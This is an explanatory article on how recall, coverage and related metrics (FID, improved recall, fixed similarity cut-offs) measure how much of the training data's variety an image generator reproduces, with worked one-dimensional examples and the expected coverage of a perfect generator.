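# Recall and coverage metrics for image generators: measuring how much of the training data's variety a model reproduces

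## What recall asks of an image generator

An image generator is a program that produces new pictures resembling those it learned from, its training set. Recall measures how much of the variety in a set of real images, ideally the training set, the generator can reproduce. Precision measures how many of the generated pictures could pass for real ones. A generator can easily have high precision and low recall. For example, it might learn from photographs of every breed of dog but produce only flawless golden retrievers. Checking its pictures for flaws would not reveal the missing breeds.

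Much of the early work on recall concerned generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. Researchers now apply the same scores to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step.

### What goes missing

A GAN trained on photographs of churches shows what low recall looks like in practice. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) ran a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with one of 336 kinds of object, over real and generated churches and compared how many pixels each kind took up. People, cars and fences took up fewer pixels in the generated pictures. The team then took real photographs containing those objects and searched for the closest picture that the later layers of the generator could produce. The resulting pictures lacked large human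 figures and the parallel lines of a fence. Looking at samples is a poor way to find such gaps because the generator filled the space with the surrounding scene instead of leaving a smeared or garbled object there.

A mode is a cluster of similar images within a distribution, such as one breed of dog or one camera angle. Mode dropping means that the generator omits or under-represents some modes of the real data. Mode collapse means that generated images concentrate in a few modes; Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, describe a generator left with only a few prototype samples. For example, a generator of handwritten digits that never draws a 4 has dropped a mode. If nine in ten of its drawings are 1s, it has collapsed, and the other digits are now scarce, so the two failures usually occur together. Papers use the terms inconsistently.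 Bau and colleagues treat them as synonyms, while *CADMA* (2026), which proposes separate scores for the two, reserves "mode dropping" for regions that the generator reaches too seldom and uses a different category for regions it never reaches.

### Why evaluators compare embeddings and not pixels

To judge whether a generator can reproduce a photograph, we need a measure of how similar two images are. Subtracting one image from the other pixel by pixel does not work. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard counterexample, in which a picture is shifted sideways by one pixel. The two versions look the same to any viewer, but the pixel distance between them can be large.

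Evaluators therefore pass each image through a pretrained network, traditionally one trained to classify photographs, and record the numbers from one of its late layers. That list of numbers is the image's embedding, and the network is the embedding model. Inception-v3, a common choice, gives 2,048 numbers per image. Each image becomes a point in a space with that many dimensions, and evaluators use the straight-line distance between two points as a measure of how different the two images are. They hope this distance is small when two images differ only by a one-pixel shift, and large when one shows a spaniel and the other a church.

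Distances between image embeddings may not match visual similarity, depending on what the network learned. Naeem and colleagues found that embeddings from classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, often give odd results on images very unlike photographs, such as handwritten digits. The same generator can also get different scores with different embedding models.

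### FID, and why one number is not enough

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced, has been the field's standard score for most of a decade. The evaluator embeds the real and the generated images with Inception-v3 and computes the mean and covariance of each set of embeddings. The covariance records how widely the embeddings spread and which of their numbers vary together. The evaluator then treats each set as if it followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and computes the distance between the two Gaussians:

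$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here μ is a mean, Σ a covariance matrix, and Tr the sum of a matrix's diagonal; the subscripts stand for real and generated. A lower FID is better, and it is zero when the means and covariances agree. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that estimating a 2,048 by 2,048 covariance matrix takes far more than 2,048 images, so evaluators typically generate tens of thousands. FID rose steadily as Heusel and colleagues added more noise, blur or black rectangles to images.

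FID cannot distinguish low recall from low precision, because its formula gives the same value when the real and generated sets are swapped. Suppose the real set contains cats and dogs, but the generator makes only cats. Swapping the sets gives a generator that makes cats and dogs when the real set contains only cats, and the FID stays the same. The first generator has low recall and the second has low precision. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) gives this merging of realism and variety as one reason later researchers turned to separate scores.

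*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the problem with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The real set held images from the first five classes. The "generated" set held other real images, starting with the first class and adding one class at a time up to all ten. FID fell until the fifth class was added and rose after that, and it was about the same with four classes (one missing) as with six (one too many). The paper also reports two GANs trained on handwritten digits that both had an FID of 49, although one produced clean images of only some digits and the other produced poor images of all ten.

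Even a very low FID doesn't show that a generator reproduces the variety of its training data. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) scored random subsets of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images against the full set. Ten thousand images, under 1% of the total, had an FID of 4.13, and fifty thousand had 0.85. A program that only replayed those fifty thousand photographs would thus beat most published generators on FID. This result is a little less damaging to FID than it sounds, since a random subset that size contains every broad kind of image in the collection. But the subset lacks the finer variety, and that loss barely raises its FID.

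Yang and colleagues report that ImageNet's validation images, which are real photographs the generators never trained on, have an FID of 1.68 against the training images, while many recent generators have reached about 1.5 or lower. By this measure, the generated images are more like the training set than real photographs are, although people can still clearly tell the two apart.

### Settings that trade variety for quality

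A generator does not have one fixed amount of variety. Most have a setting that makes individual images better and the whole collection narrower.

In GANs the setting is truncation. A GAN turns a list of random numbers into an image, and during training those numbers often come from a bell curve. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) applied truncation to BigGAN, an ImageNet generator, by redrawing any number that fell beyond a chosen threshold when generating images. This removed unusual images, many of them bad. As the threshold approaches zero, the images converge on a single typical one. FID improves slightly at first, then gets much worse as the images lose variety. StyleGAN, a GAN best known for faces, has a similar setting, usually written ψ, that pulls every input toward the average. Setting ψ to 1 means no truncation,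 and setting it to 0 makes every image the same.

Diffusion models have guidance. At each step a diffusion model estimates the noise that it should remove. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, made two such estimates, one with the class label or prompt *c* and one without it, and pushed the result past the first and away from the second:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z, c) - w\,\epsilon(z)$$

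With *w* = 0 there is no guidance. As *w* grows, the images match the label more closely and look more alike. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) attributes this loss of variety to guidance approximately sharpening the distribution of images for a given prompt, which makes its main modes more probable and its rarer ones less so. According to the analysis in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025), strong guidance reduces variety in the picture as a whole when applied in the early steps, and in the details when applied in the late steps. In one of its examples, a futuristic city at sunset, late guidance produced nearly identical flying cars across samples.

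A recall score therefore applies to a generator at a particular setting. A paper may report its best score at one setting and show sample images generated at another. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) remarked that researchers at the time optimised FID and then almost always showed images from a truncated model in their papers.

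### The precision-recall curve of 2018

Sajjadi and colleagues borrowed the terms precision and recall from the evaluation of classifiers. Call the distribution of real images P and that of generated images Q. They looked for a common part μ that both distributions contain:

$$P = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\nu_P, \qquad Q = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\nu_Q$$

The remainder ν_P is what the generator misses, and ν_Q is what it adds that does not belong. If such a split exists, Q has precision α at recall β. Usually many splits exist, because when the generator makes too much of one thing and too little of another, we can count the mismatch as either surplus or shortage. The metric therefore includes every attainable pair (α, β) instead of a single one, and the best pairs form a curve.

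When the images fall into a finite number of categories ω, the curve is easy to compute. For each positive number λ,

$$\alpha(\lambda) = \sum_{\omega} \min\bigl(\lambda P(\omega),\, Q(\omega)\bigr), \qquad \beta(\lambda) = \frac{\alpha(\lambda)}{\lambda}$$

Suppose the real images are half cats and half dogs, and the generator makes 90% dogs and 10% cats. At λ = 1, precision and recall are both 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. At λ = 1.8, precision is 1 and recall is about 0.56. At λ = 0.2, recall is 1 and precision is 0.2. If the generator made no cats, recall could not exceed 0.5 at any λ.

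Real images do not come in a short list of categories, so "Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall" groups them by similarity. The paper embeds the real and generated images with an Inception network, pools them, and sorts the pool into 20 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. P and Q are the shares of the real and generated images in each cluster. Because k-means starts at random, the paper repeats the procedure several times and averages the curves. To compare many models at once, it reduces each curve to two numbers: F₈, which weights recall far above precision, and F₁/₈, which does the reverse.

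The precision-recall curves crossed for the two generators of digits with an FID of 49. The one that drew clean but few digits had higher precision up to a recall of about 0.6, and the other had higher precision beyond that. The method also detected differences within a mode. When two GANs had both collapsed to drawing 1s, the one that sometimes tilted them had slightly higher recall.

### Where the clustering failed

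Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested the 2018 method on four StyleGAN set-ups that differed in truncation and training time, and it gave incorrect results for the most truncated one.

| Set-up | Generated faces | FID | Result of the 2018 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High quality, very similar to each other | 91.7 | Lowest precision of the four |
| B | Good quality, more varied | 16.9 | Nearly perfect |
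| C | More varied still, some distorted | 4.5 | Nearly perfect |
| D | Varied, nearly all of low quality | 16.7 | Nearly perfect |

Set-up A should have had high precision and low recall, and D should have had low precision. FID did no better at separating B from D. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues gradually removed truncation from a single generator, precision and recall as measured by the 2018 method both rose, although image quality was falling.

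They hypothesize that truncation packs many generated images into a small region of the embedding space. K-means may then give that region its own clusters, which contain no real images, and this lowers the measured precision. Using fewer clusters reduces the problem but inflates recall. If they are right, the error comes from the clustering and not from the 2018 definition, under which a generator of realistic but repetitive faces can still reach a precision of 1.

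### Recall as a probability

The 2019 revision dropped the curve and kept its two end points, the highest attainable precision and the highest attainable recall. Recall in this sense is the probability that a random real image lies in the support of the generated distribution:

$$\mathrm{Recall}(P, Q) = \Pr_{X \sim P}\bigl[X \in \mathrm{supp}(Q)\bigr]$$

The support of a distribution is, roughly, everything it can produce, however rarely. For a finite list of categories, it is the set of categories with probability above zero. Recall is the probability that a random real image lies in the support of the model's distribution. Conversely, precision is the probability that a random generated image lies in the support of the real distribution.

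Under this definition, recall does not depend on how often the generator produces something. The generator that makes 90% dogs and 10% cats has a recall of 1, and would still have a recall of 1 if only one in a million of its images showed a cat. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues write that recall "only measures the extent". Of the two forms of mode dropping, strict recall therefore detects omission but not under-representation.

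Two image generators can produce similarly realistic images but differ widely in recall. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists ImageNet scores computed with the 2019 method. BigGAN-deep, a later version of BigGAN, has a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.28. The diffusion model DiT-XL/2 has almost the same precision, 0.83, but twice the recall, 0.57.

Nobody can compute the definition directly, however. An evaluator has only a finite sample of a generator's output, commonly 50,000 images. A mode that turns up once in a million images has about a 5% chance of appearing in such a sample, so in practice it counts as missing. Even a perfect generator won't reproduce a given photograph exactly, so its recall would be zero if only exact matches counted, while a generator stuck on one picture would have a recall of 1 if any distance were accepted. Every score therefore needs a definition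 of "close enough" between these extremes. The 2018 method accepted images in the same cluster. Its successors draw a neighbourhood around each generated image (improved recall, the 2019 score) or around each real one (coverage, the 2020 score of Naeem and colleagues).

### Which real images to compare against

The definition also doesn't specify where the evaluator gets the real images, which are called the reference set. There are three possibilities.

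The training images are the natural reference set for measuring how much of its training data a generator can reproduce. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues interpret their recall score for an untruncated StyleGAN as roughly the fraction of the training set it can reproduce, and note that this is generally well below 100%. The weakness of this approach is that a generator that memorised its training images and output copies of them all would score perfectly.

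Held-out images come from the same source as the training images, but the generator never saw them, so memorising does not help it. Recall measured against them shows whether the generator covers the kind of image it was trained on, which is slightly different from whether it covers the training images themselves. Held-out images also differ a little from the training images because they are a separate and often smaller sample from the source. The FID of 1.68 between ImageNet's validation and training images gives some idea of how much.

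When the training data are secret or too large to handle, the evaluator may use an unrelated public collection of photographs instead. A low recall score could then mean either that the generator dropped a mode or that the mode was never in its training data. Recall also can't detect the loss of anything missing from the substitute collection. If that collection holds only photographs, a generator could lose every style of painting in its training data without any change in its recall.

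## How an image comes to count as covered

Most papers use one of three rules to decide when a generated image is close enough to a real one: improved recall, coverage, or a fixed cut-off that applies the same distance everywhere. Under each rule, the score is the share of real images that have at least one generated image close enough.

In the formulas below, R is the set of real embeddings, G is the set of generated ones, and |R| is the number of real images. The straight-line distance between a real embedding x and a generated embedding g is ‖x − g‖. The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if false.

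### Improved recall: neighbourhoods around generated images

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compute improved recall in four steps:

1. Embed equal numbers of real and generated images.
2. For each generated image g, measure the distance to every other generated image. The distance to the k-th closest is its k-nearest-neighbour radius, r_k(g).
3. Draw a sphere of that radius around each generated image.
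4. Count the real images that lie inside at least one sphere, and divide by the number of real images.

$$\text{improved recall} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\,\lVert x-g\rVert \le r_k(g)\ \text{for at least one } g\in G\,\bigr]$$

Swapping R and G gives the matching precision score.

The rule assumes that the generator could produce anything within the distance between a generated image and its neighbours. This is reasonable where generated images are dense. But an isolated generated image has distant neighbours and so gets a large sphere, which credits the generator with the widest range of images where there is the least evidence that it can produce them. *Position* (2025), a critique of this family of scores, points out that a real image needs to be in only one sphere to count, so a single oversized sphere can raise the score by covering many real images.

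Kynkäänniemi and colleagues knew about the oversized spheres. When they rated the realism of individual generated images, they discarded the half of the real images' spheres with the largest radii, because an image that landed in one of those could get a badly wrong rating. They kept every sphere for precision and recall. For precision, they argued that the large spheres are thinly scattered and few images in a big sample will land in them. Naeem and colleagues think the problem is worse for recall, because generators tend to make many unrealistic but varied images, and the spheres around those images extend well beyond what the generator can produce.

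With 50,000 images in each set, improved recall requires about 1.25 billion distances among the generated images and another 2.5 billion between generated and real ones. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues needed about eight minutes for this on one graphics processor, compared with four minutes for FID and 14 for generating the images. The evaluator has to compute new radii for every generator and for every version saved during training.

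### Coverage: neighbourhoods around real images

Coverage uses the radius of the real image instead. For each real image x, the evaluator finds the distance r_k(x) to its k-th closest neighbour among the other real images, then checks whether any generated image lies within that distance:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\,\lVert x-g\rVert \le r_k(x)\ \text{for at least one } g\in G\,\bigr]$$

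This formula differs from the first only in using r_k(x) instead of r_k(g). Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) proved in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* that the rule can be restated using a pool of the real and generated images. Ties aside, a real image counts as covered if at least one of its k nearest neighbours in that pool is generated.

This rule assumes that the spacing of the real images indicates how close a generated image must be to count as a match. A generated image must be very close to a real one in a crowded region, but can resemble it more loosely in a sparse region. A real outlier also has a large neighbourhood, but it distorts the score much less than a generated outlier distorts improved recall, because its neighbourhood determines only whether that one real image counts as covered. Naeem and colleagues also expected fewer outliers among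 real images than among generated ones.

Park and Kim (2023), in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, object that coverage ignores the distances between generated images. If the real images are widely spread, a few tightly packed generated images can fall inside the neighbourhoods of many real images at once, and the score will be high although the generator produces little variety.

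Coverage saves computation when there are many generators to compare, because the evaluator computes the real images' radii once per dataset and reuses them. For each new generator, the evaluator only has to find the closest generated image to each real one.

### A fixed cut-off

The simplest rule uses one distance τ for every image:

$$\text{score}(\tau) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\mathbf{1}\Bigl[\,\min_{g\in G}\lVert x-g\rVert \le \tau\,\Bigr]$$

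Many papers use cosine similarity instead of distance. This is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A real image then passes if its highest similarity to any generated image is at least some value s. If the embeddings all have length 1, the two versions are interchangeable, because

$$\lVert x-g\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(x,g)$$

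A similarity of 0.97 is then a distance of about 0.24, and a similarity of 0.85 is a distance of about 0.55.

Studies of copying also use this formula. In *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models*, Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on brain scans and reported the percentage of training scans that had at least one duplicate among the generated ones. A high score is bad when the cut-off is strict, because the formula then measures copying, but good when the cut-off is looser and the formula measures coverage.

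Most copying studies, however, search in the opposite direction. They look for the closest training image to each generated image and report the share of *generated* images that match closely enough. The two percentages can be very different. If a generator produces only a thousand copies of one training image, all of its output is copied, but it has covered just that one image.

A fixed cut-off assumes that a given distance means the same degree of difference everywhere in the space. *SolidMark* (2025) describes how this assumption failed for an earlier measure of copying based on pixel distance. Most of the supposed copies were nearly monochrome pictures, such as a small bird in a large blue sky, which are close in pixel distance whether or not the generator has copied anything. Neighbourhoods that adapt to the local spacing are meant to avoid this problem.

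A fixed cut-off needs no radii, so it requires calculating the fewest distances of the three rules. The search can still take too much computation if the reference set is a whole modern training set. *Safer Prompts* (Reißinger, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied Stable Diffusion 2, which Stability AI trained on about 2.3 billion captioned images. Comparing against all of them was infeasible, so the researchers searched a subset of 12 million, or about 0.5%, and could not detect copies of images outside it.

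Approximate search tools are faster, but *Fast and exact fixed-radius neighbor search based on sorting* (2022) notes that they can take a long time to build an index and need extra settings. They can also bias the score. If the tool misses the closest generated image, a metric with a fixed cut-off may wrongly count a real image as uncovered. In improved recall, missing a generated image's true neighbours makes its radius too large, which raises the score.

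### A worked example on a line

The differences are easiest to see in a one-dimensional embedding space. Let k = 1, and suppose the real images form two modes, one at 0, 1 and 2 and the other at 10, 11 and 12. The generator has learned only the first mode. Its six images are at 0.2, 0.6, 1.1, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.3.

To compute improved recall here, we set each generated image's radius to its distance from the closest other generated image. The image at 0.2 has a neighbour at 0.6, so its radius is 0.4 and its neighbourhood runs from −0.2 to 0.6, which includes the real image at 0. The image at 1.1 has a radius of 0.5, so its neighbourhood includes the real image at 1. The image at 1.9 has a radius of 0.3, so its neighbourhood includes the real image at 2. No neighbourhood extends beyond 2.7, so the other three real images are not covered and improved recall is 3/6.

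For coverage, each real image's radius is the distance to its closest real neighbour, which is 1 for all six images. The real images at 0, 1 and 2 have generated images within that radius, but those at 10, 11 and 12 do not, so coverage is also 3/6. Both scores are right, since the generator has missed half of the real images.

If the last generated image moves from 2.3 to 7, it is in a region with no real images. It might be a garbled picture that belongs to neither mode. Its closest generated neighbour is at 1.9, so its radius becomes 5.1 and its neighbourhood runs from 1.9 to 12.1. That range contains the entire second mode, so improved recall rises to 6/6, even though the generator still makes nothing like the images at 10, 11 and 12. Coverage stays at 3/6, because the image at 7 is not within 1 of any real image.

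Coverage can also overstate variety, as Park and Kim describe. If the generator makes only one picture, at 1, over and over, that picture is within 1 of the real images at 0, 1 and 2, so coverage is still 3/6. Improved recall does better here, with a score of 1/6, because the copies have a radius of zero and only the real image at exactly 1 counts.

For a fixed cut-off, all that matters is how far each real image is from the closest generated one:

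| Real image | Distance to closest generated image, original set | Distance after moving 2.3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3 |
| 11 | 8.7 | 4 |
| 12 | 9.7 | 5 |

On the altered set, the same generator scores 2/6 with a cut-off of 0.15, 3/6 with 0.3, 4/6 with 3.5 and 6/6 with 5. The score stays at 3/6 for any cut-off from 0.2 up to just under 3, but outside that range it depends heavily on the cut-off. The evaluator can't find this range from the formula, and real photographs differ by degrees, so they may not have such a range.

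Park and Kim propose a compromise in which all generated images share one radius, but the data set its size. They average the k-nearest-neighbour radii of the generated images and multiply by a constant a. They also replace the yes-or-no test with a graded one, in which a real image gets more credit the closer it is to generated images:

$$\text{P-recall}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\Bigl(1-\prod_{g\in G}\min\Bigl(1,\frac{\lVert x-g\rVert}{\rho}\Bigr)\Bigr), \qquad \rho=\frac{a}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} r_k(g)$$

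The paper uses k = 4 and a = 1.2. In the example, with a = 1.2 but k = 1, moving the generated image from 2.3 to 7 raises the shared radius from 0.46 to 1.4 and the score from about 0.38 to 0.49. The outlier still affects the score through the average, but its radius no longer reaches the second mode. In a sample of 50,000 images, one outlier would barely change the average.

### Why k is usually 3 or 5

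The usual setting for improved recall is k = 3 with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe k as a compromise, since a small value leaves holes in the generator's estimated range and a large one makes that range too big. When they tried different values on various datasets and GANs, the scores rose fairly consistently with k, saturating at 0 for low values and at 1 for high ones. They settled on 3 because it avoided both extremes most of the time, and they used 50,000 images because that was already standard for FID.

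Naeem and colleagues complained that these values had no known principle behind them. For coverage, they required an expected score above 0.95 when the real and generated images come from the same distribution. The expected score is about 0.969 with k = 5 and falls just short of 0.95 with k = 4. They used 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, which was enough to make the 0.969 figure accurate and kept the computation manageable.

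This is a better reason than the one for k = 3, but it ensures only that a perfect generator scores well, not that a bad one scores badly. Neither choice of k is based on a judgement of how different two pictures can be and still count as the same kind of thing.

Radii never shrink as k increases, so raising k never lowers either score. In the worked example's original set, coverage is still 3/6 at k = 2 but reaches 6/6 at k = 3. Each real mode has only three images, so an image's third-closest neighbour has to be in the other mode. The real image at 10 gets a radius of 8, which reaches down to 2 and includes the generated image at 2.3. Improved recall stays at 3/6 for every possible k, because the generated images are close together and even their largest neighbourhood ends at 4.4.

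Coverage is therefore unreliable for any mode with k or fewer images in the reference set. With k = 5 and 10,000 real images, those are the modes that make up 0.05% of the set or less. An average ImageNet class would have about ten images in such a sample, so a variety within a class, such as an unusual colouring of a dog breed, could easily have five or fewer.

The effect of k also depends on the sample size. With k = 3 and 50,000 images, each neighbourhood reaches to the closest 0.006% of its own set. With k = 5 and 10,000 images, it reaches to the closest 0.05%, about eight times the share. *EmbeddGAN* (2026) reports recall with the second pair of settings and uses Inception-v3 instead of VGG-16, the embedding model of the 2019 paper, so its recall scores are not comparable with those in the 2019 paper.

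Improved recall can rise when the generator produces fewer distinct images. In a StyleGAN test, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced a random subset of the generator's inputs with the average input, which produces the same typical face each time. Recall rose slightly, which they call an artefact of the method. With fewer distinct images, the remaining ones are further from their neighbours and so have larger radii.

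Sykes and colleagues suggest setting k in proportion to the square root of the sample size, which would mean a k of about 100 for 10,000 images. In the theory of nearest-neighbour classifiers, k has to increase with the number of samples, but more slowly, for the estimate to converge on the right answer. Their proof applies to their own estimator, which draws neighbourhoods with one half of the data and tests them on the other, so it does not show that k = 100 is right for improved recall or coverage as other papers compute them.

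### A cut-off means nothing outside its embedding

Papers on copying show most clearly how fixed cut-offs vary. In *CPSample* (2024), Kazdan, Sun and colleagues modified diffusion models to stop them from reproducing training images, and used cosine similarity to check whether this worked. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) checked generated embryo images with SSCD, a network designed to recognise copied images. Reißinger and colleagues used CLIP, a network that places images and their captions in a shared space. Scardace and colleagues trained their own network to imitate SSIM, an older formula that compares the structure of two aligned images.

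| Work | Images | Embedding | Cut-off (cosine) | What it is meant to mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazdan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Unspecified feature space | 0.97 | Nearly identical images |
| Kazdan and colleagues | CelebA faces | Unspecified feature space | 0.95 | Nearly identical images |
| Kazdan and colleagues | LSUN churches | Unspecified feature space | 0.90 | Images that are sometimes nearly identical |
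| Reißinger and colleagues | Varied web images | CLIP | 0.85 | High risk of copyright infringement |
| *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* | Embryos | SSCD | 0.85 | Possible copying |
| Scardace and colleagues | Brain scans | Network trained to imitate SSIM | 0.85 | Duplicates |

The value 0.85 appears three times by coincidence. It does not represent the same degree of similarity each time, because each embedding has its own scale. A pair of images with a similarity of 0.85 in CLIP space could have almost any similarity in SSCD space. The 0.97 of Kazdan and colleagues is also hard to apply, because the main text of their paper describes the feature space only as "defined by FAISS", and FAISS is a library that searches embeddings but does not produce them.

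Even within one feature space, Kazdan and colleagues needed a different cut-off for each dataset. They also warn that exceeding it is necessary but not sufficient for two images to look very alike.

*ScoreDial* (2026) shows how much similarity scores can vary between datasets. It used SSCD on four small training sets to measure the similarity between each training image and its closest neighbour in the same set. The average was 0.87 for tyres, 0.66 for food, 0.56 for soap and 0.28 for interiors. The tyre set included mirrored copies of some images, which raised its average, and the interiors set had only 100 images. The closest match between a generated image and a training image was 0.69 for tyres, at about the 15th percentile of that training set's own scores, and 0.32 for interiors, at the 74th percentile. The interiors match was therefore more suspicious, despite its lower score.

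### Calibrating a cut-off

To choose a meaningful similarity cut-off, an evaluator can collect pairs of images that should count as matches and pairs that should not, embed them all, and look for the value that best separates the two groups.

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) used real photographs of celebrities to set a similarity threshold. They needed it to check whether a training image whose caption named a person really showed that person. They used a face-recognition network to compare photographs of the same person and photographs of different people. The lowest average similarity for the same person was 0.56, and the highest for different people was 0.36. Any threshold between these values would have separated the two groups perfectly, so they chose the midpoint, 0.46.

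Setting a cut-off was harder for artists' styles. Verma and colleagues embedded paintings with a network specialised in style and found that some pairs by different artists were as similar as pairs by the same artist, so no cut-off could avoid every mistake. They chose the one with the highest F1 score, which balances the share of accepted pairs that are by the same artist against the share of same-artist pairs that are accepted. The chosen cut-off was 0.278 for classical artists and 0.288 for modern ones, although a similarity of 0.28 in a face-recognition space would indicate two different people.

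A cut-off calibrated in this way captures only the distinction used to sort the pairs. The 0.46 cut-off distinguishes one person from another, so if a generator always showed a celebrity from the front, every profile photograph of that person might still count as covered. To measure coverage of camera angles, the evaluator would need pairs sorted by angle, and probably a different embedding, since designers of face-recognition networks try to make them ignore the angle. The method also relies on the embedding working the same way for generated images as for real ones.

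The other option is to use human labels, and people can label generated images directly. Scardace and colleagues sorted pairs of brain scans into "different", "similar" and "duplicate", with cut-offs at 0.60 and 0.85. They chose these values by trying every multiple of 0.05 on a validation set. To test the result, three experts labelled 13,170 pairs, each with one real and one generated scan.

Random pairs would have included very few duplicates, so for each real scan Scardace and colleagues selected the three closest generated scans by a separate similarity formula, plus three at random, for experts to label. This puts more of the experts' effort into difficult cases, but it also makes duplicates much more common than they are in practice, and the cut-off with the best F1 depends on how common they are. A cut-off tuned on such a balanced set will tend to be too lenient for a search through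 millions of mostly unrelated pairs, where even a small error rate produces many false matches.

Without labels, the reference set can supply the standard, as in *ScoreDial*'s percentiles. *CLUE* (2025) did something similar for a version of Stable Diffusion trained on eardrum images. It measured the distance from each real image to its tenth-closest generated image and set the cut-off for coverage at the median of "all k-NN distances". Recall rose from 50% with ordinary fine-tuning to 70% with the most varied version of the new method.

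A cut-off based on a median can change with the generator being evaluated. If an evaluator took a new median over each generator's own real-to-generated distances, every generator would score about 50%. *CLUE* reports a score of 70% for three diagnoses pooled together, but 87%, 65% and 82% for the same diagnoses separately, an average of 78%. Pooling adds more generated images that could match a real one, so with a constant cut-off it should not lower the score. The cut-off probably differed between these comparisons, in which case their percentages can't be compared directly. An evaluator can avoid this by setting the cut-off once, from real images alone, and using it for every generator.

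### Reporting the whole curve

An evaluator can also compute the score at every cut-off and plot the results. This takes little extra computation because the rule already requires the distance from each real image to its closest generated one, and the curve shows what share of those distances falls below each cut-off.

For the altered set in the worked example, the curve rises to 3/6 at a distance of 0.2, stays flat until 3, and climbs to 6/6 at 5. The flat stretch shows that half of the real images have a close match and the other half have nothing near them. A reader could not tell this from the 4/6 at a cut-off of 3.5 alone.

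A curve also shows whether the ranking of two generators depends on the cut-off. Suppose a second generator makes images at 0.4, 1.4, 2.4, 10.4, 11.4 and 12.4. It covers both modes, but every real image is 0.4 away from its closest match. The original generator scores 3/6 at cut-offs of both 0.3 and 0.5, while the second scores 0/6 at 0.3 and 6/6 at 0.5. Either generator could look better in a paper that reported only one cut-off. The two curves show that the original makes closer matches for half of the real images, while the second makes slightly looser matches for all of them.

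The risk is greatest when many images lie near the cut-off, as they did for Reißinger and colleagues. They selected 67 captions that had already led Stable Diffusion 2 to produce a close match, and generated 75 images from each. With plain prompts, 41% of the images exceeded the similarity cut-off of 0.85. With their most effective rewritten prompts, which told the model to avoid known images and check its own work, under 10% did. Similarities for the plain prompts were most often around 0.85, so a slightly different cut-off would have changed the 41% considerably. But the paper's plots of the full distributions show that the rewritten prompts lowered similarity generally, so the improvement does not depend on the exact cut-off.

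Sykes and colleagues recommend the 2018 precision-recall curve, which can show when a generator makes some modes too rarely. It isn't interchangeable with a curve over cut-offs, which varies how similar two images must be to count as a match and treats a mode as covered even if only one generated image comes close.

Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues (2024), in *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations*, argue more broadly against measuring variety at a single scale, and criticise both recall and coverage for their sensitivity to parameter choices. Their alternative estimates how many effectively distinct images a set contains as the scale changes from coarse to fine, and takes the area under the resulting curve. It needs no reference set, so it measures how varied the generated images are, not which real images they cover. Computing the area still requires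 choosing a range of scales. They stop at the scale where the estimate reaches 95% of the number of images in the set, or at the median of those scales when they compare several sets.

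## What mathematics says the scores should be

A perfect generator would produce images from the same distribution as the real ones. Its recall would be 1 by definition, but its coverage would usually be lower. We can calculate how much lower without running a generator or choosing an embedding model.

### The coverage of a perfect generator

Coverage misses a real image only if all k of its nearest neighbours, in the pool of real and generated images, are real. When both sets come from the same distribution, nothing about an image's position shows which set it belongs to. With large sets of equal size, each neighbour is as likely to be real as generated, so the chance that all k are real is the chance of k heads in a row:

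$$\mathbb{E}[\text{coverage}] \approx 1 - \frac{1}{2^k}$$

This gives 0.5 for k = 1, 0.875 for k = 3 and 0.969 for k = 5. Naeem and colleagues proved the exact version for N real and M generated images:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{coverage}] = 1 - \frac{(N-1)(N-2)\cdots(N-k)}{(M+N-1)(M+N-2)\cdots(M+N-k)}$$

The fractions come from drawing a real image's neighbours one at a time, nearest first. There are N − 1 other real images and M generated ones, so the closest neighbour is real with probability (N − 1)/(M + N − 1). If it is, the next is real with probability (N − 2)/(M + N − 2), and so on. The result is the same for every distribution and number of dimensions, but it depends heavily on the relative sizes of the two sets.

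| Real images | Generated images | Expected coverage of a perfect generator (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.9999 |
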